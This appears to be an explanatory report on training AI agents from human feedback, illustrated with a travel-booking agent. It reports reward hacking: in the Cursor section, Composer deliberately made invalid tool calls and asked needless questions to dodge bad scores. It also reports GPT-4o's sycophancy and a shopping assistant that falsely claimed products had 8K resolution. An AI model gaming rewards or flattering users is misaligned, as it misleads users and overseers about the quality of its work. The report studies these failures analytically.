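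OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

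Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward, so it was badly suited to catching a model that had learned to please.

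OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early trial, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

This is the company's own early assessment. It contains no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it can't show that the ratings alone caused the problem. ChatGPT was also mainly advising its users rather than acting for them. The case is still useful to a firm with a new agent because it shows that users can like an agent in a trial even if it isn't doing good work.

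### Cursor's live training of a coding agent

Cursor applies the same idea to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Developers usually train coding agents on simulated tasks, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company uses real users instead:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users, and its software records how they respond.
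2. The company turns these responses, drawn from billions of tokens of use, into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights to favour behaviour that earned high rewards.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained rather than an older one that behaved differently. But the feedback is noisy and the model needs a lot of data to improve, so a firm with a hundred travellers couldn't train its agent this way.

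Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved version, agents' edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference might be due to chance.

A higher share of surviving edits can also be misleading if the agent attempts fewer difficult edits. Suppose an agent makes one edit per task, and 90% of its edits survive on 70 easy tasks and 50% on 30 hard tasks. The overall rate is 78%, and the agent could raise it to 90% by refusing every hard task. Cursor reports that earlier live training of Tab, its autocomplete tool, produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted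 only about 1% more suggestions in total, if they did the same amount of work. But they did benefit from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people adjust their requests in response to a model's earlier answers. A model can therefore raise its score by leading users to ask for things it already does well, without getting better at handling any particular request.

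#### Two ways that Composer avoided bad scores

When training its Composer model, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making an invalid call. If a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example effectively 0, an invalid call gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

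The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions may have been useful, but the reward gave it a reason to ask even when the answer would not have changed what it did. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it, but doesn't explain exactly what it changed.

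#### Do real users expose these tricks sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are "less forgiving". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This assumes that the reward does capture what users want, which a developer needs to find out.

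Their two cases only weakly support the argument. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the training system was discarding those examples. Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, which a developer can also do in a simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar monitoring during simulated training. The model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool except the command line, and the company added rewards to correct such behaviour. Cursor also found reward hacking in the simulated tasks used for Composer 2.5. Developers have therefore caught tricks both in deployment and in simulation, and Cursor doesn't compare how quickly they were caught in each.

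Some outside evidence suggests that direct reactions make a better reward than a model's prediction of them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, argues that real feedback is less open to reward hacking. In a live test, training on real feedback raised viewing time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But viewing time is itself a reaction, so the test can't show whether the recommendations were better for the viewers.

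Cursor's argument is most convincing for faults that users notice immediately, such as code that doesn't run. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that nobody finds for a month would earn the same reward as sound code. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will work for hours between user reactions in future. Users would then have a complete result to judge, but they would see less of how the agent reached it.

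### Asking again once the result is known

People can give better feedback on an agent's advice after they have experienced the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback at that point, or showing people a simulated result before they rate the agent. When someone rates advice immediately, the rating depends on what she expects to happen, and the agent can raise it by making her too optimistic. Once she has seen the outcome, her rating depends less on what the agent led her to expect.

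The simulated version uses a language model to predict the outcome of the user's decision. These predictions may be wrong, but the model's input doesn't include what the agent told the user, so the agent can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating.

To test this, Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants with simulated customers. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. Buying a product that failed the requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. A suitable purchase had a value equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained an assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the average value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that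 two televisions had 8K resolution. An assistant trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome correctly said that none of the three did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

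| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Training on hindsight feedback cut the regret rate by nearly two-thirds and hardly lowered immediate ratings. A firm that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

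The effect is large, but the task suited the method. Participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had given them, the assistants' replies were written in advance, and whether a purchase was good depended on a single fact. The training feedback also came from a language model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

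Real outcomes can take a long time to appear, and the person may never report them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that people who act on bad advice may regret it later without returning to the conversation to say so. The travel firm would therefore have to ask Dana about her booking after the trip and link her answer to what the agent did.

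Even after the trip, Dana can judge only what happened. If a third of meetings move, two-thirds of the unchangeable tickets will look like good bookings, and she may give a sound booking a bad rating because of a storm. When a rule matters only if something goes wrong, the firm should check the ticket rather than rely on her rating. It could also ask her to imagine that her meeting has moved, show her what each ticket would then cost, and have her rate the booking again.

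## When the people giving feedback are inconsistent

Suppose Dana rejects an 08:20 flight in March and thanks the agent for one in May. She may have pressed the wrong button in March. She may have judged each flight against the agent's usual bookings, which had become worse by May. She may have stopped reading the confirmations by May. Or a colleague who likes early flights may have answered from her account in May.

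Each cause of inconsistency calls for a different response. Asking again helps when someone has made a mistake, but it only annoys someone who has stopped paying attention. If two people want different flights, averaging their answers can produce a booking that suits neither. If Dana has changed her mind, the agent should replace its old note.

### Random slips

The usual model of slips assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If u(A) and u(B) are the values of two options to a person, the probability that she chooses A is

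P(A over B) = e^(βu(A)) / (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B))).

This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, and the Bradley–Terry model is the same formula with β = 1. The constant β measures how closely her choices follow her values. If Dana values the 10:15 flight one point more than the 08:20, she chooses it 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and 95% when β = 3. Her choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value. If she picks the 10:15 three times in four, she may have a mild preference and choose carefully, or a strong one and choose carelessly.

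People often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a fixed preference and made mistakes independently, each answer would match that preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people and ignores their option to answer "about the same". Consistency was low when the first answer was only "slightly better", as the Boltzmann model predicts. The researchers used only the clearer judgements to test their models.

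Several reviewers can correct each other's slips. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84%. A majority of five is right 90% of the time. But reviewers who look at the same confirmation may all miss the same thing. Suppose it misleads everyone in 15% of cases and each reviewer is right in 88% of the rest. Each is still right 75% of the time overall, but a majority helps much less:

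| Reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 85% |

Asking Dana five times isn't the same as asking five people, because she will probably remember her first answer or repeat the same misunderstanding.

Taking a majority vote also lowers accuracy if most individual answers are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human judgements of a simulated robot hand contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. When 60% of answers are wrong, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer. The paper treats these contradictions as noise, but the people may have been judging something the programmed reward left out, such as how natural the movement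 looked.

### Training on faulty feedback

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built an early standard test of how well learning methods cope with imperfect feedback. Simulated teachers compared two short clips of a simulated robot, and each had at most one departure from perfect judgement:

- One always chose the clip with the higher reward.
- One followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1.
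- One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One declined to compare two clips if neither contained much of value.
- One called two clips equal if their rewards were close.
- One paid more attention to the end of a clip. Each step counted 0.9 times as much as the next, so a step 20 places before the end had only 12% of the final step's weight.

Lee and colleagues tried two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often did badly with the Boltzmann teacher and the one that was wrong 10% of the time. Label smoothing, a common remedy that treats every answer as slightly uncertain, didn't help. On the harder walking task, teachers that could call two clips equal or decline to compare them were more useful than the perfect teacher, which always chose one clip. A travel agent should probably let Dana answer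 "no difference" too.

The methods in that test are now old, but researchers still use its simulated faults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these faults to feedback on single clips. Simulated faults are convenient because the researcher knows the right answer, but real people may combine several faults or have different ones.

If a developer knows how often people give the wrong answer, it is possible to correct for this during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Let ε be the error rate, L the training loss if the recorded choice is right, and L_swap the loss if the choice should have been the other way round. The corrected loss is

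[(1 − ε)L − εL_swap] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33L − 0.33L_swap. Averaged over four right answers and one wrong one, the terms that favour the wrong option cancel, leaving the loss that error-free answers would have produced. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero, because the answers contain no information. Just below 0.5, the correction works on average but needs a lot of data. At ε = 0.45, for example, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so a few answers can push the model far in the wrong direction. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 5% and 20%.

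Theory also gives some grounds for optimism. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Im and Li that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. But *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most methods for handling noise assume every answer is equally likely to be wrong, and that they do well in tests built on the same assumption. It instead models errors that depend on what the person is judging. Dana's errors are of this kind. She is nearly always right about whether a flight is too early but often wrong about whether a ticket meets the firm's rules, so one average error rate would be too high for departure times and too low for tickets.

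One way to estimate a person's error rate is to show her some items twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that this often measures an annotator's care better than comparing her answers with an expert's, especially on questions that divide people evenly. That makes sense, because a careful annotator may have different tastes from the expert. But repetition can't detect a consistent mistake. If Dana approves the unchangeable £140 ticket both times, her answers match even though both break the firm's rule.

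### A scale that moves as the agent improves

Some apparent inconsistency comes from people judging an action against what they have come to expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The workers scored each of the dog's steps from −50 to 50. In the third and last round, every worker saw the dog take the same safe but roundabout route. The workers differed only in what they had seen it do in the first two rounds.

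| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score for the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the safe but roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The same step therefore earned mild praise from people who had seen worse and criticism from everyone else. The paper proposes a learning method called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

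A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose Dana values the 06:40 flight at 2 points, the 08:20 at 6 and the 10:15 at 9. If her feedback matched the advantage, she would react as follows:

| What the agent usually books | Reaction to 06:40 | Reaction to 08:20 | Reaction to 10:15 |
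|---|---|---|---|
| 06:40 | 0 | +4 | +7 |
| 08:20 | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| 10:15 | −7 | −3 | 0 |

An agent that usually books the 06:40 flight tries the 08:20 and gets +4 from Dana. Once it books the 08:20 regularly, it tries the 10:15 and gets +3. If it treats these numbers as fixed rewards, it concludes that the 08:20 is better and goes back to it, although Dana prefers the 10:15. If it keeps booking the 10:15 instead, her reactions fall to zero, and its estimate of that flight's value falls too.

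COACH avoids this mistake by using feedback to change how often the agent takes an action, without storing the feedback as the action's value. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. The +3 therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the 10:15, and Dana's later silence doesn't reverse that.

The paper demonstrates the failure on a real robot with TAMER, an older method that learns a fixed reward for each action. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying near the ball, then taught it to drive forward at the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one more reward. The robot then drove forward, because this single reward was so much smaller than the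 earlier total that it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying below its estimate for moving.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used strategies that COACH can exploit, so an ordinary user might get worse results.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. If people had reported the advantage exactly, a dog that kept taking the roundabout route would have scored zero for it, not −18.3. The participants seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the goal. Dana may also misjudge the agent's habits if she sees only one booking a month.

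OpenClaw-RL's training formula, like COACH's, uses a score to make an action more or less likely, so it avoids TAMER's mistake. A memory system can still make that mistake. For example, if Dana was pleased with an 08:20 flight only because the agent had been booking 06:40 flights, the note "Dana was pleased with the 08:20" is misleading. A note that she prefers 08:20 to 06:40 would remain true as the agent improves.

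Direct comparisons also make people agree more with one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people rated each image and also compared images in pairs. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of pairs when they compared them directly, but on 52.7% when the researchers inferred their choices from the ratings. The gain is useful, but people still disagreed about many pairs.

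### Attention that fades

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, an early agent that took part in an online chat community called LambdaMOO and had to learn from whatever feedback people gave it. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two people or staying silent, and anyone present could reward or punish it.

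During five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. People reacted to at most about 5% of the actions. Most people soon lost interest, with 218 giving 20 reactions or fewer. One member, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

Cobot's average reward fell as the experiment went on, even though it had learned what the few people with strong and consistent tastes wanted. User M, for example, liked "roll calls", a word game popular in the community, and Cobot learned a policy for User M that chose them 99% of the time. User M nevertheless gave less feedback of both kinds as the months passed. A developer who looked only at the average reward would have concluded that the agent was getting worse.

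Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in reward. People may have grown bored with actions they had once enjoyed, or they may have stopped rewarding Cobot because it was already doing what they wanted. The agent should change its behavior only if the first explanation is right, but reward would fall in either case. Members also introduced errors by sometimes rewarding or punishing Cobot for replies unrelated to the nine actions it was learning to choose among.

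Dana's thanks will probably become rarer in the same way. The firm could ask her about a few random bookings, which would give it answers from months when she had no particular reason to write.

Requests for approval make it harder for people to stop giving feedback, because the agent waits for an answer, but people may start answering without reading. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in Claude Code, which it interprets as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate could also be high because nearly all the requests deserve approval.

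The approval rate doesn't show how well users catch dangerous requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 13.6% of those, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment. If they started refusing every dangerous request, the overall approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point and remain at about 97%.

Users reject plans far more often, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, since several plans may be safe and the user may want only one. The planted dangerous commands are better evidence of inattention because they had a right answer. The fall in refusals over a session also fits inattention. But Anthropic doesn't state whether it chose the moment of the test at random, so the fall may partly reflect a larger share of fast clickers among testers who had already answered fifty prompts.

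Many users also choose to stop answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can run almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written their own rules to allow shell commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to permit almost any command. Each rule is one decision about a whole class of actions, but an agent that learned from every action that went through would treat it as thousands of separate approvals.

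The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for hired annotators. The travel firm could similarly show a reviewer a booking that breaks a known rule from time to time. If she approves it, the firm should give less weight to her other recent approvals and probably send her fewer requests.

### People who want different things

If the agent learns from several people without recording who gave which answer, their differences can look like noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the person's identity, their instructions or even the day of the week.

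They prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. In an election, the equivalent is for each candidate to get one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below them.

Suppose Dana, Ben and Chloe are flying to Madrid and can choose among four flights. Ben and Chloe want to leave as early as possible. Dana wants the 10:15, would accept a later flight, and likes the 06:40 least.

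| Flight | Points from Ben | Points from Chloe | Points from Dana | Total | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:40 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 10:15 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 12:30 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 15:00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

The agent learns to book the 10:15 for everyone, although two of the three prefer the 06:40 to every other flight. The 10:15 may be a reasonable compromise if all three have to travel together. If they travel separately, it is the wrong booking for Ben and Chloe. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every rival head to head.

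The result also depends on flights nobody will take. If the training data contained only the 06:40 and the 10:15, the 06:40 would win two votes to one. It loses in the larger set because Dana ranks both afternoon flights below the 10:15 but above the 06:40, which earns the 10:15 two extra points.

People who understand this have a reason to lie. If Ben falsely ranks the 10:15 last, its total falls from 7 to 5 and the 12:30's total rises to 5, so his favourite wins with 6.

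A majority can also outvote a minority that has much more at stake. In an example from the paper, a chatbot helps school students apply to college, and most of its users come from wealthier families. These wealthier students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth -1 point to each of 80% of students and 50 points to each of the other 20%. Its average value is 9.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out.

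Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when differences between people are hidden, no method can always correctly rank options by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons record which option each person prefers, but not how strongly.

If hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every option, then under a few technical conditions standard preference learning still ranks the options by average value. Ordinary mistakes can add variation of this kind, but a disagreement about early flights doesn't, because it affects early flights most. The Borda result assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options. A deployed agent mostly gets feedback on the options it already favours, so its training may follow some other rule that nobody chose.

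To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of values for each option instead of one number, so that a wide range indicates possible disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model wasn't given the aim behind each comparison. The responses accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% in the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% in the combined data. The drop suggests that the combined data lacked important information.

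They then scored each response by the low end of its range, which penalises responses that satisfy one aim and badly fail the other. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Scoring by the low end cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

A wide range can also come from slips, so the firm would still need to find the cause. If Dana gives the same answer when asked twice and Ben consistently gives the opposite one, they disagree. If each contradicts their own earlier answers, their apparent disagreement may be mostly noise.

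For user preferences, the simplest remedy is a separate profile for each person. Cobot learned a separate policy for every member and combined the policies of whoever was present, so User M's 594 reactions didn't dominate everyone else's. But each profile has less data. Most members gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn anything clear, and its policies for them stayed close to random.

Grouping similar people is a compromise, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* does this when each user has given little feedback. *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several reward models to handle annotators who use different criteria. With a new employee, an agent could start from the preferences of the group that best matches her first few answers, until it learned her own.

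Separate profiles don't help when people have to share one result, such as a hotel for the whole team, or when they disagree about an organisation's standard. A named person then has to decide, as the head of travel does for borderline tickets. That person should ask people how much each option matters to them as well as which one they prefer. Reviewers' criteria may also change as they see more cases, so whoever decides should record the date and the reasons.

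### Why behaviour can't reveal which choices are mistakes

Each method so far assumes something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

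Suppose Dana always books late and pays £230 for a seat that cost £140 a month earlier. She may value keeping her plans open and be acting sensibly. She may want to save money but keep putting off the booking. She may even want to waste money and be choosing effectively to do so. All three explanations predict the same bookings, so observing more of them can't rule any out.

The proof is that for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so every reward is compatible with the behaviour. Without further assumptions, whatever policy an agent follows, there is therefore some compatible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

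One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour allows a program to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But three useless explanations are almost as simple as π:

- The person wants nothing in particular and just follows π.
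- The person wants to do exactly what π does and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π does and always fails.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to include details such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They also show that simplicity can't determine even the direction of a preference. If a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, so does the opposite reward combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward, and this second explanation is only slightly longer.

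People manage to understand one another because they share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and several could help an agent:

- **People usually choose what they value more.** The Boltzmann model with a positive β rules out the explanation in which a person always fails to do what she wants. But if Dana repeatedly books late through procrastination, the model mistakes the habit for a preference.
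- **People are close to this model but depart from it in regular ways.** A learner can start with noisy but sensible choices and adjust its picture of the person's errors as it gets more data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt at this promising.
- **People make similar mistakes when the goal is known.** The firm could ask Dana to find the cheapest changeable ticket on ten practice trips, learn how she errs, and use this to interpret her real bookings.
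- **People's explanations deserve some trust.** If Dana writes, "I meant to book this weeks ago", the agent can treat the delay as a mistake. This is also an assumption, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

The practice trips work because the firm sets the goal and can check each answer against it. The firm has no such check for Dana's dislike of early flights, so the agent has to decide how much to believe her about that.

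## When preferences or the environment change

A correction can be right when someone gives it and wrong a year later. Suppose the travel agent has stored Dana's dislike of early flights, the firm's £250 fare limit and her request for shorter emails. Several things could make these notes wrong, and only some of them are changes in Dana.

| What happened | Stored corrections that become wrong | How someone might notice |
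|---|---|---|
| Dana stops minding early flights | Her note about departure times, and perhaps related notes about hotels | She objects to late bookings |
| Dana turns out to mind early flights only on Mondays | The same note, which was always too broad | Her objections all concern one kind of trip |
| The firm changes the fare limit, or an airline redesigns its site | The rule for every employee, the examples filed under it, or the instructions for the old site | The head of travel announces it, or the site returns errors |
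| The operator replaces the underlying model | Notes that made up for the old model's habits, and everything stored in its weights | Many users see a difference on the same day |

Some of these errors cause few complaints. If the limit rises to £300, an agent still using the old limit will keep asking permission to buy £280 tickets, and people will probably approve them. If the limit falls, the agent will overspend until the finance department notices. Whoever changes a rule therefore has to update the agent too.

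Replacing the model can also turn a good note into a bad one. Dana asked for shorter emails because the old model was long-winded, and a terser model that follows the same note may write emails that are too short. The firm can rerun its past test cases before the switch, but it first has to update any whose right answer has changed.

### A slip or a change of mind

Suppose Dana rejects a 10:15 flight and asks for the 06:40, which contradicts the agent's note. She may have changed her mind, or she may have made a mistake or had a reason specific to that trip. Say the chance of a change was 2% beforehand, and that she contradicts the note in 90% of her reactions after a change and 10% without one. The odds of a change start at 2 to 98, and each contradiction multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One contradiction makes a change 16% likely, two make it 62% likely, and three make it 94% likely. A reaction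 that fits the old note divides the odds by 9, so one contradiction and one fitting reaction leave the probability at 2%.

The 10% is a guess, but a study of moral choices gives some idea of the range. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Those figures may include some real changes of mind, and choosing a flight is a different sort of decision. They still show how much the answer depends on the slip rate:

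| Contradictions in a row | Chance of a real change if slips are 6% | If slips are 10% | If slips are 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 82% | 62% | 29% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 65% |

The agent could update its note at once, wait for another contradiction, or ask Dana. Suppose again that she checks one booking in twenty and loses 20 minutes to each wrong one. A wrong note then lasts for about 20/0.9 = 22 bookings before she contradicts it. If the agent updates after one contradiction, it has an 84% chance of replacing a good note with a bad one, so she can expect about 19 wrong bookings on average and lose more than six hours. If it waits, she can expect about 3.4 wrong bookings and lose 69 minutes. If it asks "Have you stopped minding early flights, or was it just this trip?", she loses one minute, provided she answers accurately, and she also has a chance to mention Mondays.

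These figures exclude further slips and assume that a wrong note always produces a wrong booking. Waiting makes sense when mistakes are easy to notice and fix. If Dana checked every booking and could fix a wrong one in five minutes, she would lose less than a minute on average by waiting. Updating at once worked for PAHF, which recovered after its users' preferences changed, but Liang and colleagues tested it on simulated users who gave accurate corrections.

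A second contradiction adds little evidence if Dana has misread the same confirmation again. A contradiction over two nearly equal flights is also weak evidence.

News about Dana's life should raise the 2%. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, once before the experience and again about two weeks later. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The chance that any one preference changes this much is lower, perhaps 10%. Starting from 10%, a single contradiction raises the probability of a change to about 50%.

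### Why choices alone don't settle it

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see whether their reasoning had changed. The 147 people who were most consistent by both measures came to rely more heavily on whichever factor mattered most to them. Their choices alone don't show why. If they had worked out what they cared about, an agent should follow their later choices, but if they had grown tired and started taking shortcuts, their earlier choices are better evidence of what they want.

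Another 153 people were inconsistent by both measures. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent one, and the group's errors generally increased as the training data aged. Keswani and colleagues recommend giving recent answers more weight when preferences have really changed, and using methods that tolerate errors when they only appear to have changed. They argue that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell the difference. Their participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions over at most two weeks, so the study can't show how preferences change over a year.

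### Changes that nobody states

Users often mention the cause of a change in their preferences without mentioning the change. Dana might tell the agent about her new baby and never say that she now wants to get home the same night. HorizonBench tests whether models can infer such changes, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversations each. A model is given a user's history and picks, from five replies, the one that best suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits the old preference.

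The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models exceeded that 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty came from something other than the change. The researchers also kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which lowers every score.

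A smaller test is more useful for deciding whether an agent should ask the user. Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations relevant to a change. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When the user also stated the change in one sentence, these scores rose to 49% and 69%. An agent can get that sentence by asking, but the models still often chose wrongly with it.

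Replacing the history with the ten passages from it most similar to the question lowered accuracy for all five models tested. A message about a new job doesn't look much like a question about how someone wants advice, so a search for similar text tends to miss it.

### Remembering how someone likes to be helped

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for a different kind of preference, such as how much explanation a user wants and whether the agent should ask before acting. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on renamed characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user has the same 14 types of preference, set separately for work and private life. The two settings differ in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference.

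Each agent spent 99 sessions with each user, covering four simulated months. In 94 of them, the user reacted to the agent's behaviour without naming the preference behind the reaction. In the other five, something the agent did turned out badly and the user changed one preference. Short tests then checked which setting the agent would choose.

The researchers combined four language models with four kinds of memory. File memory is a running summary that the agent reads in full. Simple RAG stores the raw messages and retrieves the ones most similar to the user's latest message. Mem0 and MemOS use a language model to turn messages into memories, which they then search. The table gives averages over the four language models.

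| What the agent had | Right setting | Right in both contexts, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
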